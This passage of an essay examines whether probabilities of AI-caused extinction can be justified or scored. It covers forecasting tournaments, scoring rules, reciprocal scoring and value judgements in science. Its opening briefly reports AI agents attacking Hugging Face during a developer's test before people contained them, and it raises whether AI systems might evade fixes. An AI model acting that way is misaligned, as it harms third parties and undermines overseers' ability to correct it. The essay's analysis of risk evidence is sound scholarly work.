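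However, slow adoption protects against fewer dangers than their argument suggests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a developer's own test, so the caution of hospitals and banks could not have stopped them. The incident counts against relying on the pace of adoption for safety, but it does not refute the view that AI is a normal technology, since people contained the agents and nobody lost control permanently.

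The two groups found much to agree on in a joint article of November 2025. They wrote that AI would remain a normal technology until much stronger systems existed, and that such systems, if they came soon, would not be normal. They also agreed that nobody had solved alignment. They still disagree, largely about how soon much stronger systems will arrive and whether people will still be able to correct them. Evidence on the first question accumulates every month. The most informative evidence on the second would come from the most capable systems that developers can still switch off. It would be especially useful to see whether fixes made to one generation hold in the next when the system has a real opportunity to evade them.

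## Can the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe be justified or scored?

Collecting that evidence will take years, and in the meantime many people in the AI debate express the danger as a single number. A 10% chance of human extinction within a few decades, for example, would be reason enough for any government to make AI a top priority. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, think governments should not rely on such numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that nobody can justify the estimates or find out which forecasters are good at making them.

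The objection that such a probability can't be justified is separate from the objection that it can't be scored. Patients trust a doctor's hunch if she has usually been right, even if she can't explain it, so a good enough record could make up for a missing justification.

### Where could the number come from?

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the premise that a government owes its citizens reasons for restricting them. A company barred from publishing its AI model deserves a reason because it can't ignore the ban the way a gambler can ignore a tipster's odds. Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic. She can count similar past cases, derive the probability from a theory they both accept, or ask the sceptic to trust her judgement.

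Counting past cases works well for car insurance, because insurers have records of many similar drivers, but it is harder for political events. No country had ever left the euro when people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would, but Philip Tetlock pointed out that forecasters could still count failed negotiations or withdrawals from international agreements. For AI, people have proposed counting extinct animal species, past economic transformations such as the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether engineers will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

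Past accidents offer some evidence about the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe, since they show how often companies ignore their own engineers' warnings. But forecasters can't get a usable percentage from them. The base rate is close to 100% if a forecaster counts species, almost all of which have died out, and close to 0% if the forecaster counts technologies, none of which has ever wiped out humanity.

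Theory can justify a probability for asteroid impacts, because physics determines the asteroids' paths and small impacts are common enough for scientists to estimate how rare large ones are. The nearest equivalent for AI is a set of attempts to use the number of computations in a human brain to predict when machines will match people. These attempts depend on a guess about the brain and a guess that AI will need about as many computations. Even if both guesses were right, we could not infer from them whether people would lose control of AI.

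Forecasters of an unprecedented catastrophe can rely only on judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the reasons participants gave in a large forecasting tournament and found the kind of speculation that anyone might offer. One suggestion was that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone.

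A reader who commented on the essay pointed out that a probability of extinction depends on both the danger and how people respond to it, which is a problem that better data wouldn't solve. If a large asteroid were heading for Earth and a space agency were certain to deflect it, the probability of impact would be close to zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the mission for that reason. Asteroid forecasters avoid this problem by assuming that nobody intervenes. That assumption is hard to define for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable anyway to sell them. A 3% estimate could therefore mean that the forecaster sees little danger, or that she sees a great danger and expects people to deal with it.

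### What an unjustified number is good for

Molly Hickman, who co-wrote the main paper on that tournament, replied that people who refuse to give probabilities still make forecasts. They just make them in words such as "negligible", which different readers interpret very differently. (She attributes that word to Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote only that good policies should help "even if the risk is negligible".)

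Hickman also thinks that changes in an estimate are informative, and gives the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, the probability of an invasion was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February, after commentators had published confident articles saying it wouldn't. The example supports forecasting wars, but those forecasters could watch troops gather at a border and learned the outcome within weeks, unlike anyone who forecasts extinction.

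Another of Hickman's examples works better, although it contains a mistake. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and sees a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the risk to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is by itself a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. The mistake supports Hickman's argument, because nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had said only that the risk was "negligible" and that an attack would make her "more concerned".

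A probability estimate can help find faults in someone's reasoning without being reliable enough to act on. Narayanan and Kapoor may agree, since they don't object to such forecasting as an academic activity. But they also tell governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they call unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. Another commenter asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. If the estimates are worthless, they don't support high confidence that AI is safe, so a policy should work reasonably well whether the risk turns out to be large or negligible.

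Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, so they list several ways forecasters might exaggerate the risk and deliberately leave out the ways they might understate it. The philosopher Huw Price places the burden on the other side. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers put it at about one in 100. Neither group had run large trials. Price thinks decision-makers must work with rough estimates like these whenever doing nothing is also a choice.

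The two positions are more compatible than they look. Price wants institutions to take the danger seriously, which may require little effort, while Narayanan and Kapoor object to halting a technology, which would mean giving up a great deal. A government could fund safety tests based on a rough guess and still demand better evidence before imposing a ban. Price's principle has a gap, though, because anyone could demand attention by describing a big enough disaster. He replies that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny, but that reply relies on the same estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor consider baseless.

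### The chance that the argument is wrong

Some forecasts of catastrophe come with a careful calculation and an extremely small probability. Before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, began its experiments, some people feared that it might create microscopic black holes that would swallow the Earth. Physicists answered that such black holes would evaporate almost at once, and that cosmic rays with even greater energy had struck planets and stars for billions of years without destroying them. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at a conference in Oxford of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰.

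Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, used the collider to show why nobody should take such a figure at face value. When experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they give the probability on the assumption that their argument is sound. If X means that the disaster happens and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

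P(X|A) is the probability of disaster given in the experts' report, and P(X|not A) is the probability of disaster if their argument is seriously flawed. Suppose the reported risk is one in a billion, but a reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, so almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

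For the collider, a reader might be far more generous and allow one chance in a million of a flaw, and one in a million of disaster given a flaw. The chance of disaster is then about 10⁻¹², and the 10⁻⁴⁰ is too small to affect it. With eight billion lives at stake, the expected loss is still less than a hundredth of one life. The correction therefore discredits Mangano's number but gives no reason to think that the collider was dangerous.

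Ord and colleagues offer some evidence on how often scientific arguments fail. Journals retract about six in every 100,000 biomedical papers, and one estimate is that they would retract between 100 and 1,000 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Researchers who checked a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of the statistical results. Most were rounding or copying errors, so they are weak evidence of how often a conclusion is wrong, and physicists may make fewer serious mistakes than medical researchers.

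It helps to ask separately about the theory, the model and the calculation. An asteroid forecaster uses a theory of gravity that has hardly ever let anyone down. She could still build a poor model by leaving out a planet that pulls on the asteroid, or make an error in the arithmetic. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The probability that the whole argument is sound is

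P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, an unknown flaw might just as well make the true risk lower as higher, but if a report puts the risk at one in a billion, there is hardly any room below that figure and a great deal above it. They argue that safety arguments can still succeed after the correction, because a separate argument for the same conclusion helps. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The physicists had this advantage, since the evidence from cosmic rays doesn't depend on whether black holes evaporate.

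The same formula limits confidence about AI in both directions. Someone might put the risk of extinction at one in a million, but accept that it would be 1% if her reasons for optimism were mistaken. She must then put the chance that they are mistaken below one in 10,000, and few arguments about an untested technology deserve that much trust. A pessimist's argument might imply a 99.5% chance of doom. If there is a 10% chance that the argument is unsound, and the risk would be 5% in that case, the overall risk falls to about 90%.

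Between these extremes, the formula doesn't help much because no one has data on P(X|not A). Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong, so anyone who corrects a model this way has to guess. A rough guess is enough to reject 10⁻⁴⁰, but not to choose between 0.4% and 3%.

### How scoring rules work

If nobody can justify a number, it might still be reasonable to trust a forecaster whose earlier numbers were good. Meteorologists worked out how to measure this in the 1950s, Witkowski (2021) reports, both to compare forecasters and to reward them for honesty. The two most common scoring rules are:

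- Brier score: the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better.
- Logarithmic score: the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better.

A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance gets a Brier score of 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. Her logarithmic score is −0.22 if it rains and −1.61 if it doesn't.

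Both rules are "proper", which means that a forecaster expects her best score if she states the probability that she really believes. If the true probability is q and she says p, her expected Brier score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

She can't change the first part, and the second is smallest when p equals q. If she thinks the chance of rain is 70% but says 90% to sound decisive, her expected score worsens from 0.21 to 0.25.

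Scoring rules differ in how they treat rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it one in a million. Under the logarithmic rule, the second forecaster scores only 0.01 better if the event doesn't happen. If it does happen, she scores −13.8 and the first scores −4.6, and she needs more than 900 similar questions where the event doesn't happen to make up the difference. Someone who had said 0% would score minus infinity and could never recover.

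Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the scoring rule inflates estimates of rare risks, because a forecaster who is unsure should report the higher end of her range. Their own footnote describes the incentive more accurately, as a reason to report the mean of the range. If she thinks that one in a million and 1% are equally likely to be right, the mean is about 0.5%. Given what she believes, that is the probability of the event, so reporting it isn't an exaggeration, even though it is much higher than one in a million.

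### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that no realistic record could expose a forecaster who exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does the same except that he never goes below 1%, so he reports a one-in-a-million risk as 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor say each forecaster would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts before there was a 95% chance that the first had the better logarithmic score, and on the order of a trillion for the Brier score. They call the exaggeration "empirically undetectable".

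The figures are based on the assumption that the two forecasters answer different questions. One may get easier questions by chance, and it takes an enormous number of forecasts for that luck to average out. In a real tournament, everybody can answer the same questions.

The following figures are a fresh calculation and don't come from the essay. The number of questions needed is roughly

N ≈ 2.7 × variance ÷ advantage²

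where the advantage is the average amount by which the exact forecaster beats the cautious one on a question, and the variance measures how much that difference jumps about. (The 2.7 is the square of 1.645, the number of standard errors that gives 95% confidence in one direction.)

The two forecasters differ only on questions with a true probability below 1%. The exact forecaster's average advantage on those questions is about 0.0025 by the logarithmic score. Only one question in a hundred is of that kind, so the average advantage over all questions is about 0.000025. Each forecaster's score has a variance of 0.25, so the difference between their scores has a variance of 0.5 if they answer different questions. The formula then gives about two billion questions. The essay's figure of a hundred million is lower because the calculation in its footnote covers only how fast the number grows as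 the 1% floor gets smaller, and leaves out the constants.

If both forecasters answer the same questions, they get identical scores on events with probabilities above 1%, so luck has far less effect. If a tournament asks only about events with true probabilities spread evenly below 1%, the advantage and the variance are both about 0.0025, and N is about 1,100.

| Who answers what | True probabilities | Forecasts needed from each (logarithmic score) |
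|---|---|---|
| Different questions, essay's figure | 0–100% | about 100 million |
| Different questions, recalculated | 0–100% | about 2 billion |
| Same questions | 0–100% | about 110,000 |
| Same questions | 0–1% | about 1,100 |

Writing 1,100 questions about unlikely events is a lot of work, but a forecasting site could write them about coups, resignations and bank failures. Gross exaggeration would show up with fewer questions. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, there was only about a 5% chance of that if the estimates were right.

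The opposite error takes longer to detect, because checking whether events that a forecaster calls one in a million are that rare would require millions of such forecasts. Even a perfect record on coups and bank failures might be little evidence of skill at predicting human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point too, using the example of a forecaster who is excellent at elections and announces that aliens will land within a year. This argument is much better than the one about a hundred million forecasts, and it doesn't require any statistics.

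### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to improve predictions, ran the largest attempt so far to forecast such risks carefully. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament lasted from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people whose forecasts in earlier tournaments had been unusually accurate, and the rest were mostly specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or climate. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and later debated them with the other group. The organisers offered prizes for persuading others and for accuracy on questions whose answers would be known by 2024 or 2030. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the results to estimate the danger from biological research, reports that participants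 typically spent dozens of hours on the task.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. Three-quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. For extinction from any cause, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports medians of 6% among experts in the various fields and 1% among superforecasters.

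Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about AI. Readers of the announcement also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. As Narayanan and Kapoor suspected, people who choose to spend months debating catastrophic risks may take them more seriously than their colleagues do.

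The wording of a question can matter even more. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in ...") estimated risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute staff member thought that experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible, which is plausible, but even a small fraction of this effect would exceed the gap between 3% and 0.38%.

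Hardly any participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this hard to explain if participants were weighing evidence impartially, and easier if they were seeking support for their existing beliefs. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were. That fits the researchers' explanation, since a forecast for 2100 carries no risk of embarrassment. It also fits a simpler explanation, that both sides expected much the same from the next few years and so had no short-term evidence to settle their disagreement. The format may also have made persuasion harder, as participants complained that they exchanged written comments with strangers and sometimes waited more than a week for an answer.

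### How the first forecasts turned out

By mid-2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and it graded them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. AI had advanced faster than either group expected. The table shows the probabilities that they had given to what happened, as the institute reports them in its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

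| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but they were surprised too. The four results are weaker evidence than four independent failures would be, because they all resulted from rapid progress in language models. Both groups were also too optimistic about clean energy, which is evidence against the view that forecasters are too cautious about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual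 figure was 0.01 million.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The median of all the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule either. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and a no-change rule can never predict an unprecedented event.

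The organisers had hoped these results would show whose long-range estimates deserve more trust. They found no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of the risks by 2100, from AI or anything else. The most accurate quarter of the participants were neither more nor less worried than the least accurate quarter. The comparison could easily have missed a real connection between skill and worry, because 38 questions measure skill imprecisely and the participants were so similar in accuracy that luck may account for much of their ranking.

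The AI results are indirect evidence about the superforecasters' 0.38%. When the organisers asked them to assume that AI would match human abilities by 2070, their estimate of the extinction risk more than quadrupled. Their low figure therefore depended partly on expecting slow progress, and AI progressed faster in the first three years than they expected. The table covers only what AI can do, so it doesn't show that the experts' 3% was right. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

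### Scoring forecasters against one another

The usual methods of forecasting tournaments are a poor fit for predictions about 2100, because organisers can't wait that long to award prizes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, say that forecasters of existential risk get slow feedback on their accuracy and have few good short-term signs of the long-term outcome. The tournament therefore also used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts.

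*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a method in which the organiser recruits forecasters with good records and divides them into two teams that can't communicate with each other. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast, and her prize shrinks with the square of her error. If she expects the other team to research the question carefully, her best strategy is to do the same and report what she finds.

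But forecasters could also agree on a lazy answer. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same answer. They can say zero without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Once they all give the same answer, whichever it is, nobody gains by being the only one to change. It helps if Anna always does the serious work and Bob and Charlie know that someone will. They then have to do it too in order to match her, provided they believe that careful research leads everyone to the same answer. That condition is hard to meet, since experts and superforecasters in the tournament researched the risk from AI for months and reached answers that differed by a factor of eight.

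Karger, Monrad and colleagues admit four more weaknesses:

- A forecaster who thinks the other team is biased has a reason to copy the bias.
- She may leave out evidence that she expects the other team to miss. A larger team reduces this problem. If each of its 50 members has a 10% chance of finding the evidence, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it.
- She may put in little effort, which is hard to notice if nobody ever learns the answer.
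- She may have a friend on the other team and agree on the answers with them.

They tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions, on subjects such as Covid-19 cases, the weather and share prices, that would all resolve at the end of the month. They randomly divided 1,284 people into three groups. One group could win prizes for matching the real outcomes, and another for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In the third group, prizes went to people drawn at random. The main measure was the error of each person's central estimate. The group predicting the panel did as well on this measure as the group predicting the outcomes, and both did better than the third group. On a measure that also covered the range of each forecast, the group predicting the panel did slightly worse than the group predicting the outcomes.

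This is encouraging, but the experiment had an advantage that a forecast of extinction lacks. The superforecasters on the panel were competing for their own prizes, which depended on the real outcomes a few weeks later, so anyone who predicted the panel was predicting people with a strong reason to be right. If the question is about 2100, each team can be scored only against the other's forecast, and two teams that make the same mistake will both score well.

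In the same study, two teams of about a dozen forecasters used the method to predict how 13 policies would affect American deaths from Covid-19. The teams largely agreed, and the researchers judge that their recommendations held up well. These forecasters also had plenty of evidence, such as death rates and the experience of other countries.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that reciprocal scoring works in cases like these, but not for AI. They doubt that extra effort brings a forecaster closer to the truth when there is so little evidence to find. They also point out that anyone who enters a future tournament can look up the 2022 medians, 3% and 0.38%. Those are obvious starting points for guessing what others will say, so estimates could converge over the years without anyone learning anything about AI.

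These scores are hard to interpret. In 2022, the participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. They may have been better judges of risk in general. But most participants gave fairly low estimates, so anyone with low estimates who assumed that others thought much as she did would have predicted their forecasts well, whether or not those forecasts were right.

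## Do values and advocacy disqualify a forecast?

As long as we can't use scores to tell whose estimates of extinction deserve trust, people tend to judge forecasters by the policies those forecasters want. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, and Green and Armstrong wanted governments to stop regulating carbon dioxide. In both cases, opponents have treated the policy goal as a reason to dismiss the forecast. These critics may mean that values distorted the forecast, or only that the forecaster campaigned for a policy after making it, and the two complaints need different evidence.

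### How sure is sure enough?

The ideal of value-free science, as Hoyningen-Huene (2023) describes it in *Objectivity, value-free science, and inductive risk*, excludes moral and political values only from the assessment of evidence. It lets scientists hold such values and choose their research because of them. Someone who chooses to study malaria, for example, probably cares about the people who catch it.

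The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953; "qua" means "in the role of") that no scientist can live up to this ideal. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A company needs very strong evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of some poison, but much weaker evidence is enough to accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

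Rudner also wanted to know how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists were that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough. He wondered whether they had ever framed the problem that way.

Ordinary statistics involves the same kind of decision. Researchers often announce an effect only if chance alone would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. When no effect exists, this rule limits false alarms to about one test in twenty, but it doesn't limit how many real effects researchers miss. Rudner quoted an admission in a statistics textbook that there was "nothing sacred" about the usual significance levels.

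### The threshold for action

For a decision with two options, the required level of confidence follows from the costs. Suppose an official must decide whether to warn a city. If she warns and nothing happens, the false alarm costs 1 unit. If she stays silent and the disaster comes, the missed alarm costs 99. With a probability p of disaster, the expected cost of warning is (1 − p) × 1, and the expected cost of silence is p × 99. The two are equal at

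p* = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed one)

which here is 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 1%. She should warn above that probability and stay silent below it. When the estimate for asteroid 2024 YR4 stood at 3.1%, these costs would have made the expected cost of a warning 0.97 and the expected cost of silence 3.07. At 0.5%, a warning would have cost 0.995 and silence 0.495. If the costs were the other way round, with 99 for a false alarm and 1 for a missed one, she would have to be 99% sure.

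The asteroid network's 1% warning threshold therefore suits anyone who thinks a missed impact is 99 times as bad as a needless warning. Someone who thinks it is only nine times as bad should wait until the probability of impact reaches 10%, even if she accepts all the astronomers' published numbers.

The formula also shows when a dispute over probabilities matters. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. If an AI safety law has costs of 1 and 99, the threshold is 1% and only the AI experts should support the law. If the costs are 1 and 999, the threshold is 0.1% and both groups should support it. If they are 1 and 9, the threshold is 10% and neither should. People can therefore argue about the probability when they actually disagree about how much a law would cost.

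However, the formula assumes that acting prevents the whole disaster. Suppose protection costs 1 and the disaster costs 100, which gives a threshold of 1%. If protection prevents only half the damage, the threshold doubles to 2%, and if it prevents a tenth, the threshold is 10%. Estimating how much damage protection would prevent requires a separate forecast of what the policy would achieve. This is the third leg of Armstrong's stool, and advocates of action often leave it out.

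### Can scientists just report the odds?

In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists can report the probabilities of hypotheses, without accepting or rejecting them, and leave the decisions to others. He pointed out that a scientist often can't know how people will use a result. The same batch of polio vaccine might go to children or to pets, and these uses require different levels of confidence, so no single level could be right for "accepting" that the vaccine is safe. Another philosopher, Isaac Levi, objected that deciding what to believe is different from deciding what to do, and that only the second depends on practical consequences.

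Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply, and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and so has still made a value judgement. This answer is rather weak, because an astronomer can offer 3.1% as her best estimate without deciding that 3.1% is certain enough to accept.

Heather Douglas pointed out in 2000 that scientists make risky choices long before they calculate a probability. One of her examples was a study of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers on three occasions between 1978 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours. If a pathologist counts every doubtful slide as a tumour, regulators may restrict a chemical needlessly, but if the pathologist counts none of them, people may be exposed to a poison. Any probability that a statistician later calculates from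 the counts depends on how the pathologist classified the doubtful slides.

The asteroid analysts also made a choice of this kind when they decided which observations to trust. Nothing suggests that values influenced that choice, but an analyst who dreaded missing an impact could have resolved the doubtful cases in whichever way made an impact seem more likely.

Gregor Betz defended the value-free ideal in 2013 by arguing that scientists can hedge. They can report a range, list the assumptions behind it, or say only that the data do not exclude something. If they weaken a claim enough, it becomes as safe as everyday facts that no one doubts, and they no longer have to weigh the consequences of being wrong. For example, the three asteroid centres could have jointly reported a probability between 0.3% and 2%.

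Hedging works if the hedged claim is still useful. An official with a 1% threshold can't tell from a range of 0.3% to 2% whether the risk exceeds it, and a defensible range for the risk from AI would cover nearly every proposed threshold. Someone also has to choose how wide to make the range, and values can affect that choice. But hedging does reduce their influence. For example, a pathologist who reports the number of doubtful slides separately lets readers decide how to count them.

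Forecasters also have a practical reason to follow Jeffrey's advice as far as possible. If a forecaster believes the risk is 0.5% but publishes 2% because a missed disaster would be so terrible, the official will apply her 1% threshold and issue a warning. But she had already set her threshold that low for the same reason, so the forecaster has counted the same harm a second time. The city then gets a warning that isn't justified even by its own values.

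### Values in place of evidence

In a 2009 book, Douglas distinguished two roles that values can play when a scientist judges a claim. In the indirect role, values help set how much evidence is enough. In the direct role, they serve as reasons to accept or reject the claim, as if wanting it to be true or false were evidence. She accepted the indirect role throughout science. She allowed the direct role when a scientist chooses what to study or rules out a cruel experiment, but never when deciding what the results show.

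For example, a safety researcher uses her values in the indirect role if she wants a hundred independent tests before she calls an AI system safe, because a dangerous one could do great harm. If she says that the system must be dangerous because otherwise the company will release it, she has substituted her values for evidence. An investor who concludes that a system must be safe because a delay would ruin the company makes the same mistake.

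Values in the indirect role matter less as evidence accumulates, because strong evidence meets a strict standard of proof as well as a lenient one. Values in the direct role can still determine someone's conclusion, however much evidence there is against it.

The distinction is hard to apply, because a scientist who dislikes a conclusion can demand so much evidence that nothing would satisfy him and still claim that he is only being careful. It helps to ask him beforehand what result would be enough, and whether he would demand as much of a conclusion he liked. Green and Armstrong would have trouble with the second question, since they demanded far more of the case for regulation than of the case for repeal.

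Douglas's account also leaves open whose values should set the threshold. A toxicologist has no special authority to decide how many needless restrictions are worth one prevented cancer. The asteroid network had an agreed threshold, so its analysts did not have to rely on their own views. Where no such rule exists, a scientist can at least state which threshold she used. Rudner thought objectivity required scientists to be precise about their value judgements, and that scientists who ignored these judgements would still make them, but haphazardly.

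### Exaggeration and least drama

Critics of climate science usually suspect its forecasters of exaggerating. An essay in the magazine Asterisk makes this case in detail, citing a 2018 *Guardian* headline that attributed to the United Nations the warning that "we have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe". The IPCC had actually found that 2030 was roughly the deadline for limiting warming to 1.5°C. Diplomats had chosen that limit, and there is no physical reason for catastrophe to begin there.

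The essay also criticizes RCP8.5, a very high emissions scenario that assumes coal use per person will increase sixfold by 2100. Thousands of papers rely on it. Such a scenario is useful for finding out how a model behaves under strong warming, but many researchers mistakenly presented it as a forecast by calling it "business as usual".

The essay's example of a heat wave in India is less convincing. One study found that climate change had made the heat wave 30 times more likely, and the essay objects that climate change made it only about one degree hotter. Both figures can be correct. If the temperature of the hottest day of the year is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one degree, one degree of warming makes a day at least three degrees above the old average about 17 times more likely, and a day at least four degrees above it about 43 times more likely. Press offices and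 sceptics who report only one of the two figures are choosing the one that suits them.

Asterisk covers only errors towards alarm. Keynyn Brysse and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists were more inclined to understate dangers than to exaggerate them, which they called "erring on the side of least drama". They attributed this to scientific norms of restraint and scepticism, and to scientists' feeling that dramatic claims need more evidence than dull ones.

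Sea level was one of their main examples. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s. It left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica because scientists did not yet understand the process well enough to agree on a number. The IPCC disclosed the omission, but many readers took 59 cm as the upper limit. Its next report, in 2013, included an estimate for the ice and gave a range of 26 to 82 cm. The 2007 projection had in effect set the acceleration at zero, a value that hardly any of the IPCC's scientists believed.

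In Rudner's terms, these scientists had weighed the consequences of error, but partly the consequences for themselves. A glaciologist who predicts a collapse that doesn't happen may be mocked for the rest of her career, while one who predicts too little has made the same mistake as many colleagues. For people on a coast, the underestimate may do more harm. If a needless warning counts as a loss of 1 and a failure to warn of a real collapse as a loss of 99, an official minimizing expected loss would warn whenever the risk exceeded 1%. If a true 2% risk is reported to her as 0.5%, she stays silent, for an expected loss of 1.98 instead of the 0.98 from warning.

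Neither tendency is general enough to justify correcting every forecast by a fixed amount. Of the 17 old temperature projections that Hausfather and colleagues checked, four were too warm and three too cool, which does not suggest a bias in either direction. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in carbon removal. Correcting a forecast for bias requires a record of errors in forecasts of the same kind.

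### What Stephen Schneider said

The remark most often quoted as evidence that climate scientists exaggerate on purpose comes from the climatologist Stephen Schneider, who spoke to *Discover* magazine in 1989. Schneider (1996) reprinted the whole remark in a letter to the newspaper of the American Physical Society. In it, he said that scientists are bound to tell the whole truth, including all their doubts and caveats, but are also human beings who want to reduce the risk of a disastrous change in climate. To do that, he said, they need public support and therefore media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios," he said, and make little mention of doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. Each scientist had to decide "what the right balance is between being effective and being honest", and he added, "I hope that means being both."

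In their testimony to Congress, Armstrong and colleagues said that some alarmists see no need to follow scientific principles, and quoted two fragments of this remark as an example. They reversed the order of the fragments, putting the clause about balance before the one about scary scenarios. They left out the duty to tell the whole truth, the double bind and the hope of being both effective and honest. These omissions make the scientist seem to favour exaggeration, when the full remark describes a conflict.

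ClimateSight's blog post *The Schneider Quote* (2009) describes how an editorial in the *Detroit News* had already removed parts of the remark. In 1996, Julian Simon, the economist who had bet against Paul Ehrlich, attributed to Schneider a sentence that Schneider had never said: "Scientists should consider stretching the truth". Simon told the editor about the error after the issue had gone to print. According to Schneider, the version that Simon then called correct still left out the context.

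The full remark is not entirely reassuring. Schneider said he had been complaining about interviews too short to cover both the caveats and the dangers. But "we have to" could mean that scientists face this pressure or that they should give in to it, and he ends with a hope, without saying what a scientist should do when she can't manage both. A sceptical reader could fairly have asked what he left out of his own interviews, though that question would have been about his interviews rather than the climate.

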